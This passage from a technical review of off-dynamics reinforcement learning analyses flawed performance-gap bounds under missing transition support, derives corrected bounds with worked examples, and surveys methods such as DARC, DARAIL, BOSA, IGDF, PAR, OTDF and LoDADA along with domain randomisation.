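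The error is in the second line of the proof, which divides only the target's support into regions. At δ = 1, that support does not include "good", so the second line omits the source's probability of 1 for "good" multiplied by its value of 10. The first line includes this term, yet the proof treats the two lines as equal. The published proposition also requires the two regions together to make up the support of P_tar. The result is the same if each state is given its own interval on a line to match the paper's continuous setting.

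For every δ below 1, the printed formula gives 9δ in this example, which is exactly right. "Good" is still possible in the target, so it counts as shared and the formula includes all its source probability. The bound approaches 9 as δ approaches 1, but drops to 0 at δ = 1, where the two environments have nothing in common after "start".

The bound can fail even when the supports partly overlap. Suppose both environments move from "start" to a fourth state half the time. The other half, the source moves to "good" and the target to "bad". The shared probabilities match and the unseen state has value 0, so the printed bound is again 0, but the true gap is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5.

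Under full support, the omission is harmless if rewards are non-negative and the number of states is finite. The total variation distance equals the total amount by which target probabilities exceed source probabilities. With full support, all of that excess lies on shared next states, so the mismatch term is at least as large as the total variation bound. The omission therefore matters only when support is deficient, which is the case the proposition was meant for.

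### Differences that cancel within an interval

The last step of the proof has a separate error, which affects continuous states even under full support. On a shared interval, Le Pham Van and colleagues replace

|∫ V_src × (P_tar − P_src)| by r_max/(1−γ) × |∫ (P_tar − P_src)|.

This is valid if V_src is constant over the interval. If V_src varies, positive and negative probability differences can cancel in the second expression without cancelling in the first.

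For example, suppose an agent jumps from "start" to a point between 0 and 2 and stays there forever. It earns 1 per step if it lands below 1 and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, points below 1 have a value of 10 and the others have a value of 0. The agent lands below 1 with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.1 in the target, and within each half all points are equally likely. The returns are 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 in the source and 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 in the target, a gap of 7.2. The agent can reach every point from 0 to 2 in both environments, so this is one shared interval, and P_tar and P_src each integrate to 1 over it. Their difference integrates to 0, so the printed bound is 0.

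If we cut the interval at 1, each half contributes 0.8 and the bound changes from 0 to 90 × 0.1 × 1.6 = 14.4, yet the proposition has no rule for where to cut. Similarly, if the next state is a number with a normal distribution in each environment, the mismatch term over the whole line is zero however far apart the means are. Putting the absolute value inside the integral, |P_tar − P_src|, fixes the problem and makes the result independent of the cuts.

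### Two inconsistencies in notation

Le Pham Van and colleagues multiply the return by 1−γ but not the value function, so the two sides of the telescoping lemma they take from Luo and colleagues differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ). At δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the normalised return falls from 0.9 to 0.81, a change of −0.09, while the right side of the lemma is −0.9. The extra factor only loosens an upper bound, and it disappears if we read their symbol for performance as the ordinary return J, as the calculations here do. The counterexamples hold under either convention, because a positive gap exceeds a bound of 0.

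The sentence after the proposition also describes the unseen term as measuring the target value, V_tar, but the formula and the proof use V_src. V_src is correct, because neither version of the lemma takes both the visits and the values from the target.

### A corrected bound with three regions

The correction below is derived here from the telescoping lemma and does not appear in the paper. For each state and action, divide all the next states that are possible in either environment into three regions:

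- shared, where P_tar and P_src are both positive;
- target-only, where P_tar is positive and P_src is zero;
- source-only, where P_src is positive and P_tar is zero.

G is then the sum of V_src × (P_tar − P_src) over the shared region, plus the sum of V_src × P_tar over the target-only region, minus the sum of V_src × P_src over the source-only region. Nothing has been lost, because any other next state has probability zero in both environments. Taking absolute values inside each sum, and replacing V_src by its maximum of 1/(1−γ) in the shared region, gives

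gap ≤ γ/(1−γ) × E[ Σ_shared |P_tar − P_src|/(1−γ) + Σ_target-only P_tar |V_src(s′)| + Σ_source-only P_src |V_src(s′)| ],

with the expectation over d_tar and rewards of at most 1 in absolute value. For continuous states, integrals replace the sums and the absolute values stay inside them.

At δ = 0.1, "good" is shared and contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1. "Bad" is target-only and contributes 0.1 × 0 = 0, and the source-only region is empty. The occupancy of "start" is 0.1, so the bound is 9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. At δ = 1, "good" becomes source-only and contributes 1 × 10 = 10, while "bad" still contributes 0, so the bound is 9 × 0.1 × 10 = 9. The bound equals the true gap in both cases.

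The paper's algorithm does not compute the bound, so its experimental results don't depend on the proposition. One part of the algorithm even reduces the omitted term, because it gives source transitions less weight the less likely they are in the target, and ideally gives zero weight to transitions that occur only in the source.

### What can be computed

The corrected bound relies on V_src(bad) = 0, which is given in the table that defines the example but does not appear in any training data. Source-only next states are easier to handle because the agent can reach them in training and learn their values.

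Without further knowledge, we have to assume that a target-only state could have the largest possible value, so the unseen term becomes the unseen mass u(s, a) times 1/(1−γ). In the example this doubles the bound to 1.8 at δ = 0.1 and 18 at δ = 1, although no return can exceed 10. The bound doubles because it counts the probability that moves from "good" to "bad" twice, once where it leaves and again where it arrives.

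With rewards between 0 and 1, there is a simpler split that avoids double counting. Let e(s, a) be the excess on shared next states, meaning the sum of P_tar − P_src over those shared next states where P_tar is larger. The only other place where the target's probability exceeds the source's is the target-only region, where the excess is u(s, a). Since the total excess is the total variation distance,

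TV(s, a) = e(s, a) + u(s, a), and so gap ≤ γ/(1−γ)² × E[ e(s, a) + u(s, a) ].

This is the earlier total variation bound, split into a part for shared next states and a part for missing ones. It needs no values and no source-only term. In the example, e is 0 at "start" and u is δ, so the bound attributes the whole loss to the missing transition. The printed proposition attributes the loss to mismatch on "good" and gives the support-deficiency term as 0, even though the missing transition is the only difference between the two environments.

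| Bound | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.9 | 9 |
| Proposition 5 as printed | 0.9 | 0 |
| Three regions, V_src(bad) known to be 0 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Three regions, V_src(bad) unknown | 1.8 | 18 |
| Shared excess plus unseen mass | 0.9 | 9 |

Both e and u still depend on the target's transition probabilities, and the expectation depends on which states the policy visits in the target, so none of these bounds can be evaluated from the source alone.

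An assumption about the value function can stand in for the missing values. Luo and colleagues show that if V_src changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and both environments are deterministic, the gap is at most γL/(1−γ) times the average distance between the two environments' next states. Suppose a robot's foot always lands 2 centimetres lower in the target than in the source, and its value changes by at most 20 per metre. The unseen mass is 1 at every step and the total variation bound is 90, which is useless, but the distance bound is 9 × 20 × 0.02 = 3.6. Luo and colleagues call the assumption strong. Value can change sharply over a short distance, for example when two centimetres separate a robot on a ledge from one falling off it.

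Kim and colleagues avoid dividing next states by support. A second version of their theorem on mixed source and generated transitions replaces total variation with the difference that each kind of transition makes to the expected value of V_tar. Each expectation covers a whole distribution, so the calculation leaves out no next state. The difficulty is that V_tar must be estimated from whatever target data are available.

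### When values make the bound tighter

The split can improve on the total variation bound only if we know something about the value of the unseen next states. Which values help depends on whether we want to limit a loss or a gain.

Think of the change from source to target as moving probability from some next states to others. With rewards between 0 and 1, the states that lose probability are worth at most 1/(1−γ). If the probability moves to a shared state, that state might be worth nothing. If it moves to an unseen state s′, the agent still has V_src(s′). Hence

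J_src(π) − J_tar(π) ≤ γ/(1−γ) × E[ e(s, a)/(1−γ) + Σ_target-only P_tar × (1/(1−γ) − V_src(s′)) ].

An unseen state with a high value therefore adds little to the possible loss. It can add a lot to the possible gain, because the agent can gain at most V_src(s′) by landing in s′. For non-negative rewards, the unseen term in Proposition 5 is the right term for bounding a gain. Making it small ensures that the target is not much better than the source, which engineers rarely worry about.

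High-value unseen transitions are common because a transition can be new even when the state it leads to is familiar. Suppose a robot stands one step from a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. In the source, pushing forward always works, so the robot's current position has a value of 9 and the goal 10. In the target, the push fails with probability 0.1 and the robot stays where it is. That outcome never occurred in training, but the robot has been in that position and can learn its value of 9 from source data.

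The loss per visit is then at most 0.1 × (10 − 9) = 0.1. The robot sometimes has to push more than once, so the occupancy of its starting position in the target is about 0.11. The bound is therefore 9 × 0.11 × 0.1, or about 0.1, which equals the true gap. The total variation bound is about 1.0, and Proposition 5 gives about 1.9 because it adds the high value of the familiar position to the loss.

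Low-value unseen states do help when rewards can be positive or negative, because "low" then means close to zero, which is in the middle of the range of values. A common case is a fall that ends the episode. The agent collects no reward afterwards, so the state's value is zero by definition and needs no estimate. If rewards elsewhere can be as low as −1, values can range from −10 to 10, and the total variation bound for the three-state example at δ = 0.1 doubles to 1.8. The three-region bound stays at 0.9 because it uses the fact that the "bad" state has a value of zero.

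Even if the values are entirely unknown, the unseen term is small for a policy that rarely encounters an unseen transition. In the version of the example where a safe action at "start" leads to 0.8 per step in both environments, a policy that picks the risky action a tenth of the time has an occupancy of 0.01 for that action. At δ = 0.1 its gap is at most 90 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the bound for a policy that always takes the risk is 0.9. But its return in the target is 7.29, lower than the 8.1 of the policy that always takes the risk.

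*Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) makes a related criticism of several recent methods that limit the gap by selecting source data whose transitions closely match the target's. It argues that the better objective is to reduce how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy in the target, and that this requires considering values as well as transitions.

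## The view that the source should cover the target

Every bound so far depends on the target's transition probabilities, which an engineer who trains in simulation does not know. One response is to require full support, which makes the unseen mass zero everywhere and leaves only errors in the probabilities, which a learner can correct for. Full support allows the source to include transitions that the target lacks, so a designer who is unsure what the target can do can add transitions to the simulator. Eysenbach and colleagues add in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* that without full support, the best behaviour in the target may be impossible in the source, and it is then unclear how an agent could learn it there.

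### Reweighting source experience

The most direct correction is importance weighting, the transition version of inverse propensity scoring. Each source transition gets the weight

w(s, a, s′) = P_tar(s′ | s, a) / P_src(s′ | s, a).

When we take the weighted average over source transitions, the source probability cancels, leaving the target probability. Under full support, the weighted average of any function of the next state therefore equals its average in the target.

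In the version of the three-state example where the source allows "bad", that transition has probability 0.01 in the source and 0.1 in the target. The weights are 0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.909 for "good" and 10 for "bad". The weighted average value of the next state is 0.99 × 0.909 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 × 0 = 9. Discounting by one step gives 8.1, the true target return, even though the agent has collected no reward in the target.

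The correction is exact on average but can be very noisy. The weights multiply across steps, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a total weight of about 13,800. A few paths then dominate the estimate. Eysenbach and colleagues call such weights numerically unstable, and weighting performed poorly in their experiments.

### What the weights leave out

If the source never produces "bad", the weighted average treats it as worth zero, the same bias that Sachdeva and colleagues proved for missing actions in bandits. In the original example with δ = 0.1, "good" has weight 0.9 and the estimated return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, which is correct only because "bad" happens to be worth zero.

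Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every return by 10 without changing which policy is better. The target return becomes −1.9. The weighted estimate becomes −1, because the agent receives −1 at "start", "good" is now worth zero, and the estimate leaves out "bad", which is now worth −10. The estimate therefore equals the source return and reflects none of the loss.

Sachdeva and colleagues saw this in an experiment. They turned an image-classification dataset into a bandit problem and removed every action that the old policy took with probability below 0.01. Ordinary weighting performed worse as more actions went missing, and much worse still when the rewards were shifted from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. Leaving an action out amounts to assuming its reward is 0, which is cautious when 0 is the minimum reward but as optimistic as possible when 0 is the maximum.

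An engineer can calculate the unseen mass from the weights, because Sachdeva and colleagues proved that the average weight and the support divergence add up to 1. In the three-state example, the average weight is 0.9, so the unseen mass is 0.1. This check is easy with a bandit log because the engineer knows both policies' probabilities. For transitions, the engineer has to estimate the ratio first.

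They also compared ways to handle unsupported actions. Banning them did poorly, probably because the ban often removed the best action. Predicting the missing rewards with a regression model worked well until they removed input features from the model. Limiting how often a policy may take unsupported actions worked well in both cases, and this is the method they recommend.

### Changing the reward instead

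DARC (Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers), the method that Eysenbach and colleagues proposed, uses the logarithm of the same ratio. It does not weight the samples. It trains the agent in the source and adds to each reward the correction

Δr(s, a, s′) = log P_tar(s′ | s, a) − log P_src(s′ | s, a).

A transition equally likely in both environments gets no correction. One that is common in the source but rare in the target gets a penalty, so the agent learns not to depend on it.

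The formula comes from matching two distributions over whole paths. In the desired distribution over target paths, a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. DARC looks for the policy whose source paths are closest to this distribution, measured by the KL divergence of the source paths from the desired ones. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the expected sum of the reward, an entropy bonus for choosing actions randomly, and Δr. For any state and action, the average of Δr over source transitions is −KL(P_src ‖ P_tar), so the correction is a penalty on average, though it can be positive for single transitions.

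DARC computes Δr without requiring P_tar or P_src. It trains two classifiers to tell source data from target data. The first takes the state, action and next state as input, and the second takes only the state and action. By Bayes' rule, Δr is the first classifier's log odds of "target" minus the second's.

Suppose the agent has visited "start" 1,000 times in the source and 100 times in the target, and that it moves from there to "bad" with probability 0.01 in the source and 0.1 in the target, as before. We expect 10 transitions to "bad" in each environment, so the odds that such a transition came from the target are 1 to 1, while the odds that a visit to "start" came from the target are 1 to 10. The difference in log odds is ln 1 − ln 0.1 = 2.3, which equals ln(0.1/0.01). Without the second classifier, DARC would treat the larger amount of source data as a difference in transitions. When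 Eysenbach and colleagues left it out, performance dropped considerably.

In most of their experiments, the agent takes one step in the target for every ten in the source. DARC uses the target steps only to train the classifiers and ignores the rewards from those steps. Because it has so few target steps, it adds random noise to the classifiers' inputs to prevent overfitting.

### The guarantee and its second assumption

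Eysenbach and colleagues prove that DARC's policy is nearly optimal in the target. They assume full support, and also that the target's best policy does about as well in the source, with its expected reward differing by at most 2R_max √(ε/2). R_max is the largest return of any path, including the entropy bonus. Under these assumptions, DARC's policy loses at most 4R_max √(ε/2) in the target compared with the best policy.

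ε is a cap on the divergence KL(P_src ‖ P_tar), summed along the policy's path. Maximising the corrected reward is equivalent to maximising the ordinary reward under this cap. By Pinsker's inequality, every policy under the cap has a performance gap of at most 2R_max √(ε/2). DARC picks the one with the highest source return. If the target's best policy is also under the cap, DARC's policy loses at most twice this gap relative to it, by the same argument that gave 2ε for the best achievable return. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most about 2.8.

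Eysenbach and colleagues say their assumption puts the target's best policy under the cap, but their proof doesn't establish this. Their lemma shows only the converse, that policies under the cap have similar returns in both environments. A policy that exceeds the cap can also have similar returns in both.

Suppose an agent at "start" chooses between two corridors. In both environments, the left corridor leads to a reward of 1 per step and the right one to 0.9. A lamp in the left corridor is lit half the time in the source and never in the target, and it has no effect on the reward. The source covers the target, and the left corridor returns 9 in both, so the assumption holds for arbitrarily small ε. But the lit lamp is impossible in the target, so its Δr is minus infinity and DARC goes right. It loses 0.9, although the theorem's bound on the loss is close to zero. The theorem holds if we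 assume directly that the target's best policy is under the cap, which is a stronger condition.

The repaired proof never uses the assumption of full support. A transition that only the target allows does not make the divergence from source to target infinite. If the target sends the agent outside the source's support with probability u, the divergence is at least −ln(1−u), so a small cap on the divergence means the policy rarely meets unseen transitions. The guarantee allows such transitions, but needs the target's best policy to avoid them most of the time.

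### DARC's experiments

The main tests used three simulated robots, a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, which worked normally in the source but had one dead joint in the target. In a fourth task, the half-cheetah earned reward for running in either direction, but the target had a wall three metres behind it. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat an agent trained directly in the target, using a fifth to a tenth as much target experience.

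Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the wall breaks their coverage assumption, since a robot can bounce off it only in the target. DARC succeeded anyway, probably because its formula heavily penalizes running backwards through the place where the wall should be, which is possible only in the source. So the robot learns to run forwards, but not what happens when it hits the wall. DARC also taught a humanoid to stand for nearly the whole episode, even though the task gave no reward. Episodes ended at a fall in the target but never in the source, so DARC penalized continuing after a fall.

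Strictly, the dead joints also break the full-support assumption, as do the restricted joints in the ODRL benchmark. These simulators compute a single next state for each state and action, and two deterministic environments can satisfy the assumption only if they are identical. Eysenbach and colleagues list the need for a sufficiently random source as the main limitation of their method and suggest adding noise. The dead joint is harmless because sending the joint no power in the source produces the same result.

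In *DARA*, Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022) applied the same correction to offline learning, using a tenth of the usual target data and a full dataset from a source robot with a different body mass. Across two robots, four kinds of dataset and six learning algorithms, correcting the source rewards raised the score in 44 of 48 comparisons, though often only slightly. In one of the better cases, a walking robot scored 50 with the small target dataset alone, 64 with uncorrected source data added, 93 with the correction and 111 with all the target data. In one of the worst, a hopping robot scored 1 with the correction and 96 with all the target data. Liu and colleagues assume deterministic transitions, for which the exact log ratio is always zero or infinite, so the finite corrections they used come from the smoothness of the classifiers.

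### Where the correction is silent

In the three-state example with missing support, the classifiers can identify transitions to "bad" with certainty because all of them come from the target. But DARC computes Δr only for source transitions, and none of those ends in "bad". The agent therefore receives a correction only for the move to "good", equal to ln(1−δ), or −0.105 at δ = 0.1. This correction depends only on how often the unseen transition happens, so it would be the same however harmful "bad" was.

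Suppose the agent can again choose the safe action, which returns 7.2 in both environments. The risky action returns 9(1−δ) in the target, so the agent should switch to the safe action once δ exceeds 0.2. If we ignore the entropy bonus, DARC compares 7.2 with 9 + ln(1−δ) and doesn't switch until δ reaches 0.83. At δ = 0.3, it still scores the risky action at 8.6, when the true return is 6.3.

Full support would not fix this. If the source gave "bad" a probability of 0.01, the corrected score at δ = 0.3 would still be 8.6. This is because DARC optimises the corrected return, which Eysenbach and colleagues show is a lower bound on the logarithm of the target's average exponentiated return, a score that good outcomes dominate. For the risky action with "bad" missing, that score is ln(0.7 × e⁹ + 0.3 × e⁰), which is also 8.6. Coverage does allow an exact correction through importance weighting,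 which recovers the right average under full support, but DARC gives up that exactness for stability.

Missing support can also make an agent miss an opportunity in the target. If the environments are swapped, the risky action always leads to "bad" in the source but leads to "good" with probability 0.9 in the target. In the source, the risky action returns 0 and gets a correction of ln 0.1 = −2.3. DARC therefore chooses the safe action and collects 7.2, though the risky action would return 8.1 in the target. The classifiers may be trained on thousands of target transitions from "start" to "good", but DARC never computes a reward for that transition because it never occurs in the source.

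### A broken source and a repair

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, ran this reversed test on robots, with the broken joint in the source and a working robot in the target. The best policy for the target uses that joint, so it performs badly in the source, which violates DARC's second assumption.

| Robot | How often the joint works in the source | DARC in the source | DARC in the target | DARAIL in the target | Trained in the target |
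|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | never | 6,995 | 4,133 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
| Reacher (arm) | never | −11.2 | −26.3 | −13.7 | −7.2 |
| Ant | 20% of steps | 5,197 | 4,280 | 5,357 | 6,183 |
| Walker | 20% of steps | 3,896 | 2,669 | 4,366 | 3,899 |

When Guo and colleagues moved DARC's policy from the source to the target, its return fell by 41% on the half-cheetah, 18% on the ant and 31% on the walker. The joint on the ant and the walker works a fifth of the time in the source, so every target transition is possible there and the losses on those two robots occurred despite full support. When the joint never worked in the source, DARC's target return on those robots was close to zero, but its source return was also much lower, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage.

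Part of the drop also seems to come from poor estimates of the correction. In the source, sending power to the dead joint leaves it limp, which can't happen in the target, so an accurate Δr would heavily penalise sending that power. The agent would then learn to leave the joint alone, and its return would be about the same in both environments. Guo and colleagues instead found that DARC sends the joint arbitrary commands. Giving the correction more weight narrowed the drop in most cases but lowered the return. Increasing the target data from 20,000 to 50,000 steps did not help, and the half-cheetah scored 4,037.

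Their repair, DARAIL, trains DARC in the source and records the sequences of states it passes through, which are meant to resemble the best paths in the target. It then discards DARC's policy and trains a new one to produce the same sequences in the target, using whatever actions that takes. A third classifier, the discriminator, estimates whether a pair of successive states came from the recordings, and its output serves as a reward. Since target data are scarce, most of the training still uses source transitions, reweighted by P_tar/P_src. The final reward is the discriminator's estimate, corrected towards the true reward using this weight.

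DARAIL beat DARC in the target on all four robots. The improvement was largest when Guo and colleagues left the joints unchanged and instead raised the target's gravity by half. The half-cheetah's score rose from 653 under DARC to 4,093 under DARAIL, and the walker's rose from 257 to 4,409. With gravity halved, however, the ant's score fell from 2,058 under DARC to 990 under DARAIL. DARC had scored only 348 in the source on that task, so DARAIL had little good behavior to imitate.

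DARAIL's theory replaces the assumption that the target's best policy does well in the source with a requirement that P_tar/P_src stay below some constant W. This requirement implies full support, because the ratio is infinite for any transition that only the target allows. The proof also assumes that DARC can produce the target's best paths in the source, which is impossible if those paths use a transition the source lacks. In practice, Guo and colleagues clip the weights to between 0.01 and 100. DARAIL is a better way to use a source that covers the target, but its theory does not explain its success with joints that never work in the source.

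### Widening the simulator

Designers can also try to achieve full support through domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new physical parameters, such as mass, friction or delay, for each training episode. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes the aim as making the target less likely to fall outside the training support. It applies the idea to language-model agents that use software tools, with random interface errors instead of random physical parameters.

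The record in robotics is mixed. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) credits randomised simulation with enabling a robot hand to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube. It also describes a 2018 experiment in which randomising the dynamics was not enough for a four-legged robot. Its policy transferred only after the engineers improved the model of its motors and randomised what they were still unsure of.

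*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) states the usual expectation that a policy will be able to perform in the target if the target's true parameters lie inside the randomised range. A direct test in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) suggests that this is too optimistic. Rizvi and Tomar trained agents to control a simulated pendulum whose mass and length they kept hidden. The true mass was 2.0, and the designer's initial guess was 1.0. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

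| Training | Range includes the true pendulum? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guess only | no | −771 |
| Random values within 50% of the guess | no | −764 |
| Random values over the whole plausible range | yes | −749 |
| Parameters estimated from 10 test runs | not necessarily | −344 |
| Parameters estimated from 50 test runs | not necessarily | −337 |

Extending the range to include the true pendulum improved the return by 15, which is within the noise, while ten measured runs improved it by more than 400. Rizvi and Tomar explain that one policy trained for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one, though they add that the wide range may have needed longer training. The agents in the fourth and fifth rows probably never trained on the true pendulum, because the estimates still contained errors, yet they did far better than the agents whose training included it.

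Randomisation did help when the initial guess was further off and there were no measurements. Rizvi and Tomar also expect it to help more when the simulator's equations are wrong. They did not test that case, since their simulator could reproduce the target perfectly with the right two numbers.

If the simulator's equations are wrong, however, widening the parameter ranges may not add the missing transition. In a simulator with rigid floors, a foot will never sink, no matter how much friction and mass vary. Automatic domain randomisation, which widens each range as the agent improves, has the same limit. As *Physical AI* notes, it adapts only the parameters that someone chose to randomise.

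Danesh and colleagues propose a way to detect the problem before deployment. They train several value estimators to agree on familiar simulated data and disagree on data from outside it, then measure the disagreement on a small log from the target. While the disagreement stays above a threshold, they widen the randomisation and train again. The test is imperfect, partly because it relies on a proposition that any target outside the range must have different values, which is false for a parameter that affects only the static on a television screen. If the disagreement never falls, they advise the designer to stop and re-examine both the randomisation and the target log, since the range may be growing in directions that never reach the target.

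## The view that learning should stay where the two environments overlap

If nobody can add the missing transitions to the simulator, the agent can still avoid the parts of the target where they occur. Call an action covered in a given state if its unseen mass there is zero. A policy that takes only covered actions never meets a transition in the target that the source forbids. The unseen mass then drops out of the bound on its performance gap, which becomes

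gap ≤ γ/(1−γ)² × E[ e(s, a) ],

where e is the excess of target over source probability on shared next states. The agent may still misjudge how often things happen, but reweighted source data can correct that. It never has to guess the value of a state that training cannot reach.

The argument for the 2ε bound on loss assumed that every policy's gap was bounded, but it also works for a smaller set of policies. If every policy that takes only covered actions has a gap of at most ε, the one with the highest source return loses at most 2ε in the target compared with the best of these policies. This holds however harmful the unseen transitions are.

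Most of the methods below use two fixed logs, a large one from the source environment and a small one from the target, to estimate which actions are covered.

### Why familiar actions are not enough

Offline algorithms avoid actions that are missing from their log. In a deterministic environment this removes extrapolation error, because a log that contains every state-action pair a policy uses also contains the correct next state for each. In *Beyond OOD State Actions* ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution"), Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that this reasoning fails when the log combines two environments. The combined log may contain an action because the source agent took it, and that action may have led to a state it never leads to in the target environment. Their Lemma 2 states that restricting a policy to actions in the combined log cannot guarantee zero extrapolation error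 in the target.

Suppose the source log in the three-state example has 1,000 visits to "start", all followed by "good", and the target log has 100 visits, 10 of them followed by "bad". The action at "start" appears in both logs, so rules about unfamiliar actions don't apply. In the combined log, "bad" follows 10 of 1,100 visits, or 0.9%, while its true probability in the target environment is 10%. A learner that relies on the combined log therefore estimates a return of 8.9, when the true target return is 8.1.

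Liu and colleagues' method, BOSA, therefore constrains both the policy and the data used to estimate values. To constrain the policy, BOSA fits a model of how often the logged agents took each action, and picks actions with high estimated value subject to a minimum average log-probability under that model. To constrain the data, it trains five models of the target's transitions on the target log alone, and counts a logged transition towards the value estimates only if all five models assign it a probability above a threshold. BOSA also lowers the estimated value of all state-action pairs in the source log to guard against optimism.

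At δ = 1 the filter works as intended. The target never moves from "start" to "good", so accurate models reject all 1,000 source transitions, and the 100 target transitions give the correct value of zero. At δ = 0.1 the filter removes nothing, because "good" has probability 0.9 in the target and every source transition passes. The error comes from the transitions to "bad" that are missing from the source log, and removing data can't add them. The extra push on source values lowers the estimate, but by an amount unrelated to what happens in "bad". This kind of filter therefore suits deterministic environments, where a source transition either matches the target or doesn't.

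Liu and colleagues tested BOSA on simulated robots. They took target data from D4RL, a standard collection of robot logs, and kept only a tenth of it. The source logs came from robots with a different body mass or with noise in the joints. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. SPOT, an existing algorithm, has the same kind of constraint on actions as BOSA but no filter. Over nine tasks, it averaged 46 with the small target log alone and 39 with added source data from robots with altered mass. BOSA averaged 63. Over all 18 tasks, BOSA reached 74.4% of the best scores that other algorithms had achieved with the full target data.

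The filter mattered even more when the added data were poor. On one hopping task, transitions generated by an inaccurate learned model cut SPOT's score from 62.5 to 0.7, while BOSA scored 66.6 with generated data. In the main experiments, however, removing the filter reduced BOSA's performance by about 20%, while removing the other constraint, on actions, reduced it far more.

### Ranking source transitions by similarity

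BOSA's filter depends on a transition model, which is hard to learn from a small log. Later methods replaced the model with a score for how well each source transition fits the target.

In *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Bai and colleagues (2024) learn the score from comparisons. Their method, IGDF, takes state-action pairs from the target log and trains a network to score the next state that actually followed higher than next states drawn from the source log. It then scores the source transitions in each training batch and keeps a fixed share with the highest scores. The scores always lie between 1/e and e, so a transition that is impossible in the target gets a low score, whereas DARC's log ratio would be minus infinity.

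The score does not measure how good the behaviour was, a limitation that Wen and colleagues acknowledge. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* reports an example, using a source log that mixed random and expert behaviour, in which selecting transitions by value alone beat IGDF and selecting by both value and dynamics alignment did better still.

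*Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents PAR, a method that keeps every source transition but lowers the reward for those that fit the target environment poorly. PAR trains two encoders on target data only. One turns a state into a list of numbers, and the other predicts the next state's numbers from the current state and action. For each source transition, PAR subtracts from the reward a multiple of the squared distance between the predicted and actual numbers. This penalty is finite even for a transition that is impossible in the target environment. The penalty makes less sense when outcomes are random. If both environments contain the same fair coin toss, the prediction that minimises squared error lies halfway between heads and tails, so PAR penalises both outcomes even though the environments are identical.

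With only about 5,000 target transitions, even the scoring networks may overfit. Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2025) avoid training one in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint*. Their method, OTDF, represents each transition as a point made up of the state, the action and the next state. It spreads one unit of mass evenly over the source points, then finds the way to move it onto the target points that minimizes the total of mass times distance. OTDF treats source transitions whose mass has to move far as bad fits, and drops the worst 20% of each batch. The calculation takes less than five minutes for a million source transitions. But because OTDF compares whole transitions, a source transition from a state that the target log never visits looks like a bad fit even if the physics there is the same.

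Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose LoDADA, which compares the source and target logs region by region. It groups the target log's next states into clusters, usually 30 or 50, assigns each source transition to the nearest cluster and discards those far from all of them. In each cluster, a classifier learns to tell source from target using the state and action that led there. The more easily it succeeds, the more the states and actions leading to that cluster differ between the two environments, and LoDADA keeps a smaller share of the source data. It keeps 90% of the remaining source transitions in the best-matching third of clusters, 80% in the middle third and 70% in the worst.

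These restrictions are mild. LoDADA keeps most transitions even in the clusters that match worst, and Xia and colleagues found that stricter ratios lowered performance. A strict rule would be unworkable in these deterministic simulators because a change such as doubling gravity slightly alters nearly every next state during a jump. "Overlap" in this literature therefore usually means that transitions are close, which differs from shared support.

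### What the bounds prove

Wen and colleagues prove a lower bound on how any policy's return changes:

J_tar(π) − J_src(π) ≥ −γ r_max/(1−γ)² × [ 2 E[ TV(P_tar, P̂_tar) ] + √( 2 KL(ρ_src ‖ ρ_tar) + 2|ΔI| ) ].

P̂_tar is the set of transition probabilities estimated from the target log, J_src is the return under the transition probabilities estimated from the source log, and ρ is the distribution of next states in each log. Mutual information measures how much knowing the state and action reduces uncertainty about the next state, and ΔI is the target's mutual information minus the source's. Wen and colleagues argue that ΔI stays bounded even when the log ratio of the transition probabilities does not.

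This argument mixes two definitions of ΔI. Suppose "start" has two buttons, and the logged agents pressed each half the time. In the source, button A leads to "good" and B to "bad", and in the target the buttons are swapped. A policy that always presses A returns 9 in the source and 0 in the target. But in both logs the button completely determines the next state, so the mutual information is the same and ΔI is 0. The next states also have the same distribution. If the target log is large enough to make P̂_tar exact, the formula therefore allows no loss. Another step of the proof instead averages both environments' terms over the source data. ΔI then reflects the swap, but it is no longer bounded and here equals minus infinity.

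The same example undermines the theory of PAR and LoDADA. Both bound the gap using a KL divergence between representations, plus a term for the difference in entropy (the spread of the next states). They link this divergence to the transitions by equating it with a difference in mutual information. With the buttons swapped, that difference is 0, but the divergence between the transitions is infinite. This flaw in the theory doesn't break the algorithms. For instance, IGDF's trained score depends on how plausible "good" is after A in the target, and would correctly rank the source's transitions last.

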